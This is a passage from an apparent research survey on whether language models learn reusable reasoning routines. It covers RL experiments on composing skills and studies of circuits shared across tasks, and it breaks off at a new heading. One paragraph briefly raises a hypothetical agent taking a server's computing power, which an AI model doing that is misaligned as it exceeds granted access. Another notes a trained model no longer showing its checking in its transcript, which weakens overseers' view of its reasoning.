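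| Familiar difficulties arrive in new combinations and begin to interact | Performance declines gradually, and extra time to reason helps | Performance holds while the difficulties are independent, then drops sharply |
| The agent fails on an unfamiliar task because it lacks a fact | It usually looked for the fact and could not find it | It often never looked, and does well once someone tells it that a fact is missing |
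| A researcher disables the components behind the routine in one domain | The routine suffers in other domains too | The routine survives elsewhere |

The predictions are a matter of degree. An AI could have a routine for handling missing facts that works throughout the sciences but fails outside them. Gillen's claim would then hold for research but not for "most other contexts". The row on disabled components also assumes that a general routine uses shared machinery. Barnett and Gillen do not claim this, because their claim is about behaviour and they expect the internals of such an AI to be messy.

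The GPU case would make a poor test. If an agent short of computing power leaves the server alone, it may not have thought of the plan, or it may have thought of it and held back because of another pattern it learned. An agent that is missing a harmless fact has no reason to hold back from looking for it, so a failure to look would be clearer evidence against Gillen's view.

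## Training experiments on whether learned parts carry over to new combinations

Small artificial tasks make it easier to know which combinations a model has already been trained on. The experimenter invents a set of operations, teaches the model each one, holds back some of the combinations and tests the model on those. A program can mark thousands of answers quickly. The experiments below mostly start from existing language models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, so the experimenters control only the last stage of training. Pretraining, the earlier stage on huge amounts of text, may have taught the models more than the experimenters assume.

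The last stage of training is usually reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes the reasoning behind them more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem if its answers are all right or all wrong. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token.

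### Learning to combine

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that transform strings of letters. One function removes adjacent duplicates, and another puts brackets round every character. The functions had meaningless names, such as func_16, so the model could not have learned from its pretraining text what each one did. Order matters when functions are nested. Removing duplicates from "aab" and then adding brackets gives «a»«b», but adding the brackets first gives «a»«a»«b», which has no adjacent duplicates to remove.

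Once the model knew the functions, the researchers split them into two sets, ran reinforcement learning on problems from one set, and tested on problems from the other. A model that practised only single functions reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on nested pairs and close to zero on anything deeper. Practice on pairs, and nothing deeper, raised accuracy on nests of three from 5% to about 30%, and on nests of four from 1% to 15%. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same pairs made almost no difference to accuracy on the deeper problems.

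The errors show what practice on pairs changed. Without it, more than half of the failures on nests of three came from ignoring the nesting, and most of the rest came from misreading how the functions fitted together. After it, the model never ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake inside a single function. The model had already learned the functions before this practice, but it lacked a routine for working out the innermost call and carrying the result outwards. That routine is itself a sub-procedure, because it serves the same subgoal whichever functions are involved.

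Yuan and colleagues found that, on problems with five nested functions, a model trained with reinforcement learning led the untrained model by 4 percentage points when each had one attempt per problem and by about 25 when each had a thousand. On single functions and pairs, the untrained model caught up when it got many attempts. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. If so, the untrained model should have caught up on the five-function problems too.

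*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, which it describes as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Models solved chains of algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped a great deal if the model had already seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples it didn't help at all, even though the model could solve each part. The results may differ because a model that never finishes a three-part chain gets no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, which their model could sometimes solve already, and Llama had presumably read a lot of nested code.

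### Finding the combination

The string problems specify which functions to combine and in what order. In Countdown, a number puzzle, the player must work out how to reach a target using each given number once and any of the four arithmetic operations. For example, with 3, 3, 8 and 8 and a target of 24, one solution is $8 \div (3 - 8 \div 3)$.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, drew each puzzle's solution as a tree, with the last operation at the root. Each branch is a smaller puzzle that might also occur elsewhere. They counted equivalent expressions as one pattern and gave all patterns roughly equal shares of the training data. The usual way of generating puzzles can produce $A+B+C+D$ in 120 ways but $A \div (B - C \div D)$ in only one, so the average score mostly reflects easy additions.

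Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers. On puzzles with five numbers, the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters each found a correct answer in at least one of 32 attempts for 68% of puzzles, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so for 75%. With six numbers, the figures were 41%, 45% and 45%, from the smallest model to the largest. This measure is generous because one correct answer is enough, even if the model can't solve the puzzle reliably. The smallest model soon produced most of the five-number patterns at least once, but it took much longer to use them reliably.

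Park and colleagues also tested new shapes at familiar lengths, because a longer puzzle may only require more of the same. They removed the pattern $A \div B + C$ and all its four-number extensions from training, and the smallest model still learned to use them. It recovered the three-number pattern before the extensions, as would be expected if it built larger patterns from smaller ones. The model could already write such expressions before this training, but it hardly ever did so for puzzles that needed them. In the language of options, the training seems to have taught it when to start a routine that it could already carry out. People who failed to apply their Tower of Hanoi strategy to the monster puzzle similarly had a usable routine but did not start it when it would have helped.

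Some shapes remained difficult. In a right-heavy expression such as $8 \div (3 - 8 \div 3)$, the complicated part comes after the division sign, so a model writing from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written the divisor. In a left-heavy expression such as $(5 \times 6 + 2) \div 4$, the complicated part comes first. For each shape, the table gives the share of the models' expressions that were correct, counting only expressions with four numbers and division at the root.

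| Shape | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (two numbers on each side) | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Left-heavy (three, then one) | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Right-heavy (one, then three) | 61% | 76% | 80% |

The gap from this lookahead problem shrinks from 16 points to 3 as the models grow, so "fundamental barrier", as Park and colleagues call the problem, is too strong a term. With subtraction at the root, the largest model did slightly better on right-heavy expressions than on left-heavy ones. Balanced expressions were easiest in every case, perhaps because their trees are shallower.

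The researchers looked for the same weakness in Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model that writes machine-checked mathematical proofs. They examined steps that split a proof into exactly two subtasks. In the supervised training data, the heavier subtask came second in 35% of the proofs. After reinforcement learning, the model put it second in 29% of its proofs for the same problems. For an unfamiliar set of problems, whose reference proofs were spread about evenly over the three shapes, it did so in 13%. This fits the lookahead account, but the researchers had only the finished model to examine, and something else in its training could have caused the shift.

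### Training on parts and training on wholes

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, built a mathematics benchmark that separates three ways of going beyond the training problems:

- Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to harder cases. A model that has counted rectangles in an octagon has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
- Compositional generalisation joins methods that the model practised separately. After finding common divisors of whole numbers and roots of polynomials, it has to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
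- Transformative generalisation requires the model to drop a familiar method that has become unworkable.

One example of the last kind is to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from three letters with $n-1$ copies of each. In training, the model solved small word-counting problems by listing cases, but here there are soon too many to list. It is far quicker to count all $3^n$ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter $n$ times, which leaves $3^n - 3$.

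Reinforcement learning on easy problems helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with harder ones of the same type, though unevenly. Accuracy on the harder ones rose by 53 points for logic puzzles and by 8 for geometry. Training on two separate skills improved both, but almost always did little for problems that needed them together. On the transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. Before training, the model did unusually well on one such set, about matrix rank, and training on the standard method lowered its accuracy there.

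Yuan and colleagues argue that the model did not learn to combine skills because this training never required it to. Their own model failed in the same way after training only on single functions. OMEGA's combinations are also harder than nested functions, because Sun and colleagues left out problems that can be solved by applying one skill and then the other. Training on some combinations might therefore help less in OMEGA than it did with strings.

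In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared training on parts with training on wholes. They used data structures, which are ways of organising data in a program, such as lists and search trees. A single-operation problem might ask a model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might add two more steps, deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, and ask for the final list, [2, 5, 4, 3].

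The researchers describe each task as a graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow leads from it to every node that needs its result. The graphs fall into three levels of difficulty. In a single-skill chain, the model repeats one operation, such as insertion, and has to stay correct over many steps. A multi-skill chain mixes insertions with deletions, so the model also has to switch between operations. In a branch-merge graph, separate lines of work later merge, and the model has to retrieve results it produced much earlier. Their example is building a segment tree, which stores summaries of many stretches of a list.

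One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on composed tasks, for the same number of steps. Problem lengths ranged from 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in the tests. At all three levels, training on single operations carried over poorly to composed tasks, while training on composed tasks improved those tasks and usually kept or improved performance on single operations. For multi-skill chains, He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in two other models. The asymmetry was largest for branch-merge graphs, where all the models stayed near the ceiling on single operations, but the model trained on single operations soon fell almost to zero on composed tasks. The model trained on composed tasks did much better on them, though its accuracy also dropped quickly as the problems grew.

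Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the model trained on composed problems practised the parts more often, because each composed problem contains many operations. This extra practice could explain some of its lead on the single-skill chains. It is a weaker explanation for the branch-merge results, because the model trained on parts had almost nothing left to learn about them.

### Why reliable parts can make an unreliable whole

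Some of the asymmetry follows from arithmetic. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and no error gets repaired, a task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $p^T$. When each step is 95% reliable, the probability of success is $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ for ten steps and $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$ for twenty. For a model to succeed at 90% of twenty-step tasks, each step must be about 99.5% reliable.

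Composed tasks can also put the model in situations that practice on the parts rarely covered. A model may have practised deletion mostly on tidy trees, for instance, and then have to delete from the lopsided tree that its own earlier steps produced. He and colleagues give a bound that covers both effects. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's error rate on single operations as they occur in training, and let $c$ stand for a situation, meaning the operation or operations that could come next together with their inputs. Situation $c$ makes up a share $q(c)$ of the single-operation training data, and $\mu_t(c)$ is the probability of meeting it at step $t$ of a composed task if nothing has gone wrong so far. Then

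$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le C\,\epsilon, \qquad C = \max_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

If training contains the situations in the same proportions as composed tasks do, then $C = T$. With an error rate of 5% and ten steps, the bound on the failure rate is 50%, not far above the 40% that independent errors would give. But if every composed task passes once through a situation that makes up only one in a thousand training examples, then $C$ is 1,000. A model that is right on 99.9% of single operations could then fail every composed task, because all its errors could fall on that situation. Branching tasks can have several operations ready at once, which never happens in single-operation training, so even perfect accuracy in that training guarantees nothing about them.

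The reverse direction, from whole tasks to their parts, is easier because every composed task begins with a single operation. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, the model's error rate on first steps can't exceed its error rate on whole tasks. Good performance on whole tasks therefore implies good performance on parts, at least on parts that resemble those first steps.

A model that fails a long task may therefore have every part it needs. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has clearly learned the operation, yet it fails almost two thirds of twenty-step tasks. Diagnosing such a failure requires measuring the parts separately and comparing the composed score with $p^T$. If the score roughly follows that curve, the model has the parts and can join them, and greater reliability would be enough. If the score falls well below the curve, the cause is unfamiliar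 inputs or the joining itself. At 99% reliability per step, a model would still complete 74% of thirty-step tasks, so accumulated errors alone can't easily explain the near-zero scores on branch-merge graphs.

This complicates one of the predictions that distinguish general planning patterns from combined habits. A sharp drop in performance on new combinations would support combined habits only if it is steeper than errors in the individual parts would cause anyway.

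### Chains of ordinary mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried composed training on ordinary mathematics problems in *Composition-RL*. They link two problems by replacing a number in the second with a variable defined in terms of the first problem's answer. For example, if the first answer is 7 and the second problem contains the number 1, they name the first answer $X$, replace the 1 with $Y$, and add the sentence "Y is 6 less than X." The model then has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second. The researchers call the number of linked problems the depth.

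They compared models trained on the original problems with models trained on chains of depth 2, and tested both on chains of depth 3.

| Model | Trained on original problems | Trained on depth-2 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

All four models improved, and the two smallest improved the most. The largest model starts with a lower score than the 14-billion-parameter model, probably because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token.

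Greater reliability on single problems could explain all of this improvement, without any new ability to combine them. If the three problems in a chain were equally hard and errors were independent, the 4-billion-parameter model's rise from 40.3% to 69.4% would correspond to a rise from 74% to 89% on each problem. The same model's average on ordinary mathematics tests also rose, from 16.6% to 20.2%, so some of the gain probably came from greater reliability.

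Two control experiments suggest that the dependence between the problems matters too. In both, Xu and colleagues used 12,000 training prompts and averaged the 4-billion-parameter model's scores over six benchmarks. Training on chains gave 30.3%. Putting the same two problems side by side without linking them gave 24.8%, below the 28.1% from the original problems. When they linked the problems but gave the model the intermediate value, the average was 28.0%. The model seems to benefit from having to find the intermediate value and then use it. Only 0.43% of the responses they analysed reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate value, so the model rarely bypassed this requirement.

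### Transfer to a different task

The experiments described so far used the same kind of task for training and testing. The dispute about research is over whether a routine learned in one kind of task works in another, and Yuan and colleagues ran a small experiment on this. They trained models on nested string functions, then tested them on Countdown with no reinforcement learning on that task.

A model that knew the basic skills of both tasks, but had practised no combinations, solved about 17% of the three-number Countdown puzzles. Further reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%. When that training included pairs of string functions, the model reached 35%. It also solved about 6% of the four-number puzzles, while the others solved close to none. A model that had practised the same pairs but never learned Countdown's basic skills failed completely.

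The comparison with single functions matters because it rules out the possibility that any reinforcement learning on strings would have helped as much. With 128 puzzles at each level, the difference between 17% and 20% could easily be chance, but the rise to 35% is much harder to explain that way. It is less certain what transferred. The routine for nested functions works from the inside out along a given path, whereas in Countdown the model has to search for the path. From practice on pairs, the model may have learned something broader, such as keeping track of intermediate results or not stopping after the first step. Either would count as a reusable sub-procedure under the definition used here only if it had a recognisable trigger and end, and accuracy scores can't show whether it did.

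The last model's complete failure matters for mattmacdermott's side of the argument because a general routine for combining skills is useless in a domain where the model lacks the skills to combine. How widely the routine applies therefore depends on how broadly the model has learned other things. He and colleagues found a similar limit. Models trained on composed tasks improved only modestly on problems that needed new skills, such as geometry in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a search tree.

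Xu and colleagues linked physics problems to mathematics problems and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on these chains. Its average over the six benchmarks was 32.6%, against 29.5% when it trained on mathematics and then on physics, and 26.8% when it trained on a mixture. Training on the chains also gave the best results in law, engineering and chemistry, none of which was a training subject. But the set contained 141,000 chains, many more than the number of original mathematics problems. A similarly large set of purely mathematical chains had already given 31.4%, so most of the improvement over ordinary training came without combining subjects.

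### Habits of checking and planning

The experiments above teach operations and test whether models can combine them. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four routines that are closer to the ones in the research argument. Verification means checking an intermediate result. The other three are planning patterns: backtracking (abandoning an approach that isn't working), subgoal setting (picking a step to achieve on the way to the answer), and backward chaining (starting from the target and working out what would lead to it).

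The study began by comparing two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which both started out poor at Countdown. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often before training, and its improvement coincided with more verification and backtracking. Llama showed little of either throughout.

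To test whether the behaviours caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on another model's example solutions that displayed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved as much as Qwen had. Two control groups were trained on blank reasoning instead, in one case padded to the same length as the real examples. Both stayed at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough to produce the improvement.

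In another condition, the example solutions all reached wrong answers but showed the right patterns of reasoning. Llama did just as well after training on these as after training on correct solutions. Since the examples contained no correct answers to copy, the benefit must have come mainly from seeing the pattern of trying something, checking it and going back. The later reinforcement learning could then reward this pattern when it produced correct answers. This is good evidence that a model can learn a routine separately from the results that routine usually produces.

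When the examples contained all four routines, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. Backward chaining and subgoal setting each survived when the examples paired them only with backtracking. A routine that would be useful in research may therefore fade if the training tasks reward something simpler. Late in training, Qwen also stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and moved on to the next attempt, so the transcript no longer showed that it was still testing candidates.

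The compounding calculation shows why such routines could matter on long tasks. If a model with 95% reliable steps catches and repairs half of its errors, its effective reliability is 97.5%, and its success rate over twenty steps rises from 36% to 60%. Verification would improve reliability in this way in any domain where the model can recognise its errors, but that can be hard. It is easy in Countdown, where checking an answer requires little more than checking a sum.

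The examples in these experiments came from Countdown itself, so the experiments do not test transfer. Gandhi and colleagues came closer to testing it by continuing Llama's pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected and rewritten to emphasise the behaviours. After reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama then matched Qwen. The behaviours had carried over from general mathematical text to a number puzzle, which is a real but small change of setting.

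### The distance from research

These experiments did not test the first step of the missing-fact routine, which is recognising a gap that nobody has pointed out. In Countdown, the model has all the numbers, and the composed data-structure problems list every operation. In *Composition-RL*, the model must find an unknown value, but the prompt names that value and includes the problem that determines it.

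The tasks in these experiments also leave little choice about how to combine the parts. Nested functions and linked problems prescribe the order of work. Countdown requires a search, but only over four operations and a few numbers. Training helped least on OMEGA's transformative problems, which come closest to presenting an unforeseen obstacle because the familiar method stops working and the question gives no sign of it. However, the model was small and was trained on only a thousand problems that rewarded the familiar method, so its failure is weak evidence about how a model that has often had to change its approach would do.

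A pilot study by He and colleagues moved a step closer to practical work by testing tool use, with models turning requests into calls to software functions. Training on requests that needed one call didn't generalise well to requests that needed several, while training on requests that needed several worked for both. Developers who want agents to carry out long projects therefore have a reason to train them on long projects and not just on the component skills. An agent trained that way probably has the component skills too, but its success at research is harder to interpret, because it may have already practised the combinations it uses.

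Research also differs from these tasks in its feedback. In a twenty-step puzzle, an early slip usually spoils the answer, and nothing outside the model's own text reveals it. A researcher who gets an absurd experimental result can go back and look for the mistake, so $p^T$ may underestimate the success rate of an agent with access to such feedback. It may overestimate the success rate where an error produces a plausible result. Studies of agents on real research tasks are needed to measure how often each happens. Testing whether two tasks improve together because they share a mechanism requires studying the network's internals.

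## Circuits shared between different tasks

Researchers can check whether two tasks, such as nested string functions and Countdown, use some of the same components of a network. They locate the circuit for one task, usually by activation patching or ablation, and test it on the other.

The simplest test is to find the second task's circuit as well and count the components that appear in both. Researchers often divide this count by the number of components that appear in at least one of the circuits. The result, called the intersection over union or Jaccard index, is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no components in common. A stricter test keeps only the first circuit, disables the rest of the network and runs the second task. If the model still performs well, the first circuit is sufficient for both tasks. If the model does the second task badly and part of the first circuit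 isn't contributing, a researcher can attempt a repair by activating that part by hand, then check whether it affects later components as it did in the first task.

### Indirect objects and coloured objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses overlap and repair to compare two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads. In the indirect-object task, the model continues a text such as "Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom gave a coin to". The right answer is "Anna", and the model always gave the right name a higher probability than the other. In the coloured-objects task, the prompt gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always named one of the three colours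 but was right only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues found both circuits by path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Changing one head's output normally affects many later components. Path patching lets the change reach only a chosen target, which shows whether the head acts on that target directly. They started with the heads that directly affected the output, then looked for the heads that affected those, and continued back through the layers.

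A head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight in the mixture it copies. The indirect-object circuit works in three steps:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "Tom" has appeared before.
2. Inhibition heads pass this on to the last position in the text, as a signal that reduces later heads' attention to "Tom".
3. Mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output. A "negative mover" head attends to "Tom" and makes it a less likely answer.

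The coloured-objects circuit begins and ends in the same way. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the "pencil" in the question matches an earlier one, and mover heads copy "blue" to the output. In the middle step, however, content-gatherer heads bring information about the pencil to the last position, where it directs the mover heads towards the right colour rather than away from the wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the content-gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left it near 50%.

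If only the most important 2% of heads at each stage are counted, the two circuits contained 32 distinct heads and shared 25 of them (78%). Three inhibition heads and the negative mover were only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers were only in the other.

The inhibition heads were active in the coloured-objects task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. To repair the circuit, Merullo and colleagues forced these three heads and the negative mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

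The higher accuracy is not very surprising, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong and in effect gave the model the answer by elimination. The effect on the mover heads is more informative. Their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7 percentage points on average, their attention to the right colour held steady or rose, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads therefore affected the mover heads as they do in the indirect-object task, although the model does not normally use this connection well when it names colours.

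Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model can't do this unaided because the information arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have identified which object the question is about by the time the inhibition heads run. This would be a small case of the problem Vendrov raised about search in transformers, where a routine at a fixed depth can use only the results of earlier layers.

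### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two sets of $K$ heads drawn at random from $N$ share $K^2/N$ heads on average. GPT-2 Medium has $24 \times 16 = 384$ heads, so two random sets of 30 share $900/384 \approx 2.3$ heads on average. Merullo and colleagues' circuits had slightly fewer than 30 heads each and shared 25.

Important heads also tend to cluster in certain layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. If both sets of 30 came from the same eight layers, they would share $900/128 \approx 7$ heads by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of whether sycophancy and lying use the same heads, includes a second test against chance that takes the layers into account. An overlap of 25 is well above either baseline.

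Merullo and colleagues picked coloured objects because the task seemed to need a similar strategy, so the 78% overlap can't be taken as typical of pairs of tasks. They also examined two less similar tasks. One was to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a plausible end year. Of the 18 components in its circuit, only 4 were also in the coloured-objects circuit and 3 in the indirect-object circuit. The other task was to name a country's capital. Its circuit shared 4 of its 16 components, all mover heads, with both of the original tasks.

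Overlap also fell in larger versions of the model. The two original tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the heads that mattered for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers or negative movers on the coloured-objects task, though they were not among the most important heads for it. A larger network can have several heads that do the same job, so counting shared heads may miss a function that two tasks share.

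### Circuits for editing strings

To run a test that keeps only one circuit, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten operations on strings of symbols in *Circuit Compositions*. "Copy" returns the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, "reverse" writes it backwards, "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, and "shift" moves the first symbol to the end. The other four each take two strings and either join them or delete one.

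Mondorf and colleagues found each circuit by training a mask that keeps some activations and replaces the others with their average values. They trained it to preserve the network's output while keeping few activations. The circuits kept between 13% of activations (for copy) and 39% (for prepend, which puts the second string before the first). They scored each circuit's faithfulness, or how closely its output matches the full network's, from 0 to 1. The circuits for the six single-string operations all scored at least 0.94 on their own tasks.

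A circuit's faithfulness score can be misleading when it is measured on a task other than the circuit's own. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on the swap task, but swapping changes only the first and last symbols of a string. On the symbols where the copy and swap answers differ, it scored 0.01, so it was just copying. Transfer between circuits was also mostly one-way. With only the repeat circuit active, the network copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but with only the copy circuit active, it never repeated a string correctly.

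Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union between 0.20 and 0.30. For circuits that keep fractions $p$ and $q$ of the activations, chance alone would give about

$$\frac{pq}{p+q-pq}.$$

The reverse and swap circuits had an overlap of 0.42, while chance predicts 0.09 because each keeps 16%. Append and prepend had a higher overlap, 0.46, but they keep 34% and 39%, so chance predicts 0.22. Relative to chance, reverse and swap are therefore the closer pair. Yet the reverse circuit solved only 1% of swap problems and the swap circuit 27% of reverse problems, so two circuits can overlap substantially and still lack what the other task needs.

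*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) gives a more extreme example. An automatic method produced a circuit containing at least 90% of the components that researchers had found by hand for the indirect-object task, but that circuit had a faithfulness of 0% on its own.

Mondorf and colleagues also joined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either circuit. The table gives the accuracy of the repeat and reverse circuits, separately and joined.

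| Activations kept | Repeat | Reverse | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat circuit | 86% | 12% | 6% |
| Reverse circuit | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Both | 69% | 10% | 78% |

Neither circuit could echo alone, but the joined circuits usually could, though they lost almost all the ability to reverse. The full network had already learned to echo in training, so the joined circuits may have worked because they contained enough of its existing mechanism for echoing, rather than because their functions were composed. A joined circuit also keeps more of the network than either part, so a fair comparison would add randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit, equal in number to those added by joining.

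### Components that almost every task needs

Random sets of components are a weak baseline because some components matter for almost any task. Components that two tasks share are evidence of a shared routine only if they matter much less for most other tasks.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied this stricter standard to six tasks, including addition, logic, indirect objects and school science questions, in five models. They compared the damage from disabling a task's own circuit with the average damage from disabling the other tasks' circuits. When circuits consisted of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one automatic circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. With the first method, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The two methods' circuits for the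 same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

The shared components were mostly feed-forward blocks, and the few shared attention heads that Li and Subramani examined in one Llama model had general-purpose roles. Circuits made of individual neurons (the units inside feed-forward blocks) gave the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons did far more damage than disabling another task's. However, the neurons that recurred across a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

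This criticism doesn't directly undermine the 78% overlap that Merullo and colleagues reported, because they compared only attention heads and found much less overlap with the task about years. But two extra tasks are a small sample, and some induction heads and a mover head also appeared in the circuit for the years task.

Other recent papers differ on how much circuitry tasks share. *Weight Patching* (2026) examined six instruction-following tasks in Llama models and found very few critical heads or neurons common to all or most of them, though the tasks shared an overall sequence of stages. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly shared a core that worked across relations.

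*CASS* (2026) removes general-purpose heads by scoring each head on how much more it contributes to a given task than to tasks on average. The top fifth of heads for each task overlapped little between most tasks, but moderately between coding and mathematics. This scoring could also hide what Gillen's argument predicts. If a routine for finding missing facts served nearly every task, its heads would contribute about equally to all of them, and the scoring would remove them along with the heads that handle grammar. The comparison therefore needs control tasks in which no facts are missing.

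### The same fact in different places

A routine for retrieving knowledge would be more widely useful if models stored each fact once, in a place accessible to any task. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether models do this by asking for facts, such as the capital of France, in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

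The researchers first followed two OLMo models through training. Suppose a model can complete a sentence with the capital of France and has learned to answer multiple-choice questions. If both formats draw on one store of facts, it should also choose Paris from a list. The smaller model could not yet answer correctly in the second format in 47.9% of the cases that tested this prediction, and the larger model in 50.3%.

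Some of these failures could occur without separate storage. Elhelo and colleagues counted a model as competent in a format once it reliably retrieved a quarter of the facts, so some failures may reflect a weak grasp of the format. Recognising an answer also takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts a model first produced itself usually appeared in other formats much sooner than facts it first picked from a list.

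In their second experiment, they looked for the storage directly. For each fact and format, they searched four models for a small set of heads and neurons that the model needed for that fact in that format but not for other facts or formats. In one OLMo model, disabling such a set for countries' official languages lowered accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

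The search favored sets of components that didn't affect other formats, so it would miss any component that all formats used. It shows that some of the components for a fact are specific to a format, but not that none are shared. The separation extended to two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a certain landmark. To retrieve the capital in these questions, a model used partly different components than when asked for it directly. A two-step routine may therefore need its own access to each fact, which supports mattmacdermott's suspicion that retrieval depends on how the model learned the material.

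In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B depended less on the components for a fact in the format being tested when it reasoned in writing before answering. Disabling those components lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Disabling the components for another format lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first, which suggests that its reasoning used them. This fits Gillen's reply that an agent can have a general habit of trying several ways to reach a fact, even if no single way always works.

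### Shared answers and changing roles

Two tasks may also share heads because their answers have the same form. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for heads that respond to the balance of evidence. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long strings of the letters B and C in varying proportions and measured how its preference between "yes" and "no" changed. They then disabled the eight heads that best accounted for the change while the model did a different task. It read sixteen reports, some implying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and answered whether one state had more support.

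Disabling the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen on the reports themselves. The heads mattered in both tasks, but both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues warn that the heads may weigh evidence or may only help to write the answer. Their tests with other answer words make the second possibility hard to dismiss. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" accounted for 77% of the letters' effect on the choice between "yes" and "no", but only 38% of their effect on the choice between "cat" and "dog". Heads chosen for "cat" and "dog" accounted for 64% of that second effect.

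The same doubt applies to Merullo and colleagues' comparison. Both tasks end by copying a word from the prompt, which is what the mover heads do. The heads that detect repeated words are harder to explain this way, because they act well before the model produces an answer. A stronger test would pair tasks that need the same intermediate step but different kinds of answer, such as a name and a number.

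Even the same heads can work differently in two tasks. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts that stated which of three links existed between points A, B and C. Some prompts asked whether A was linked directly to C, and others asked whether there was a path from A through B to C. In one small model, one head's effect on a later head was negative for the path question and slightly positive for the direct-link question, although the stated links were the same.

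In a further experiment on two larger models, changing the early activations made the models answer about a different link from the one requested, and the same later heads then responded to that link. This could be one reading routine applied to a new target, as expected of a reusable sub-procedure. But the heads' effects on later components also changed, so they weren't simply applying one fixed operation to new input. A list of important heads would show neither change. Adding a vector that induces a particular reasoning step tests function more directly.

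### Whether overlap predicts accuracy

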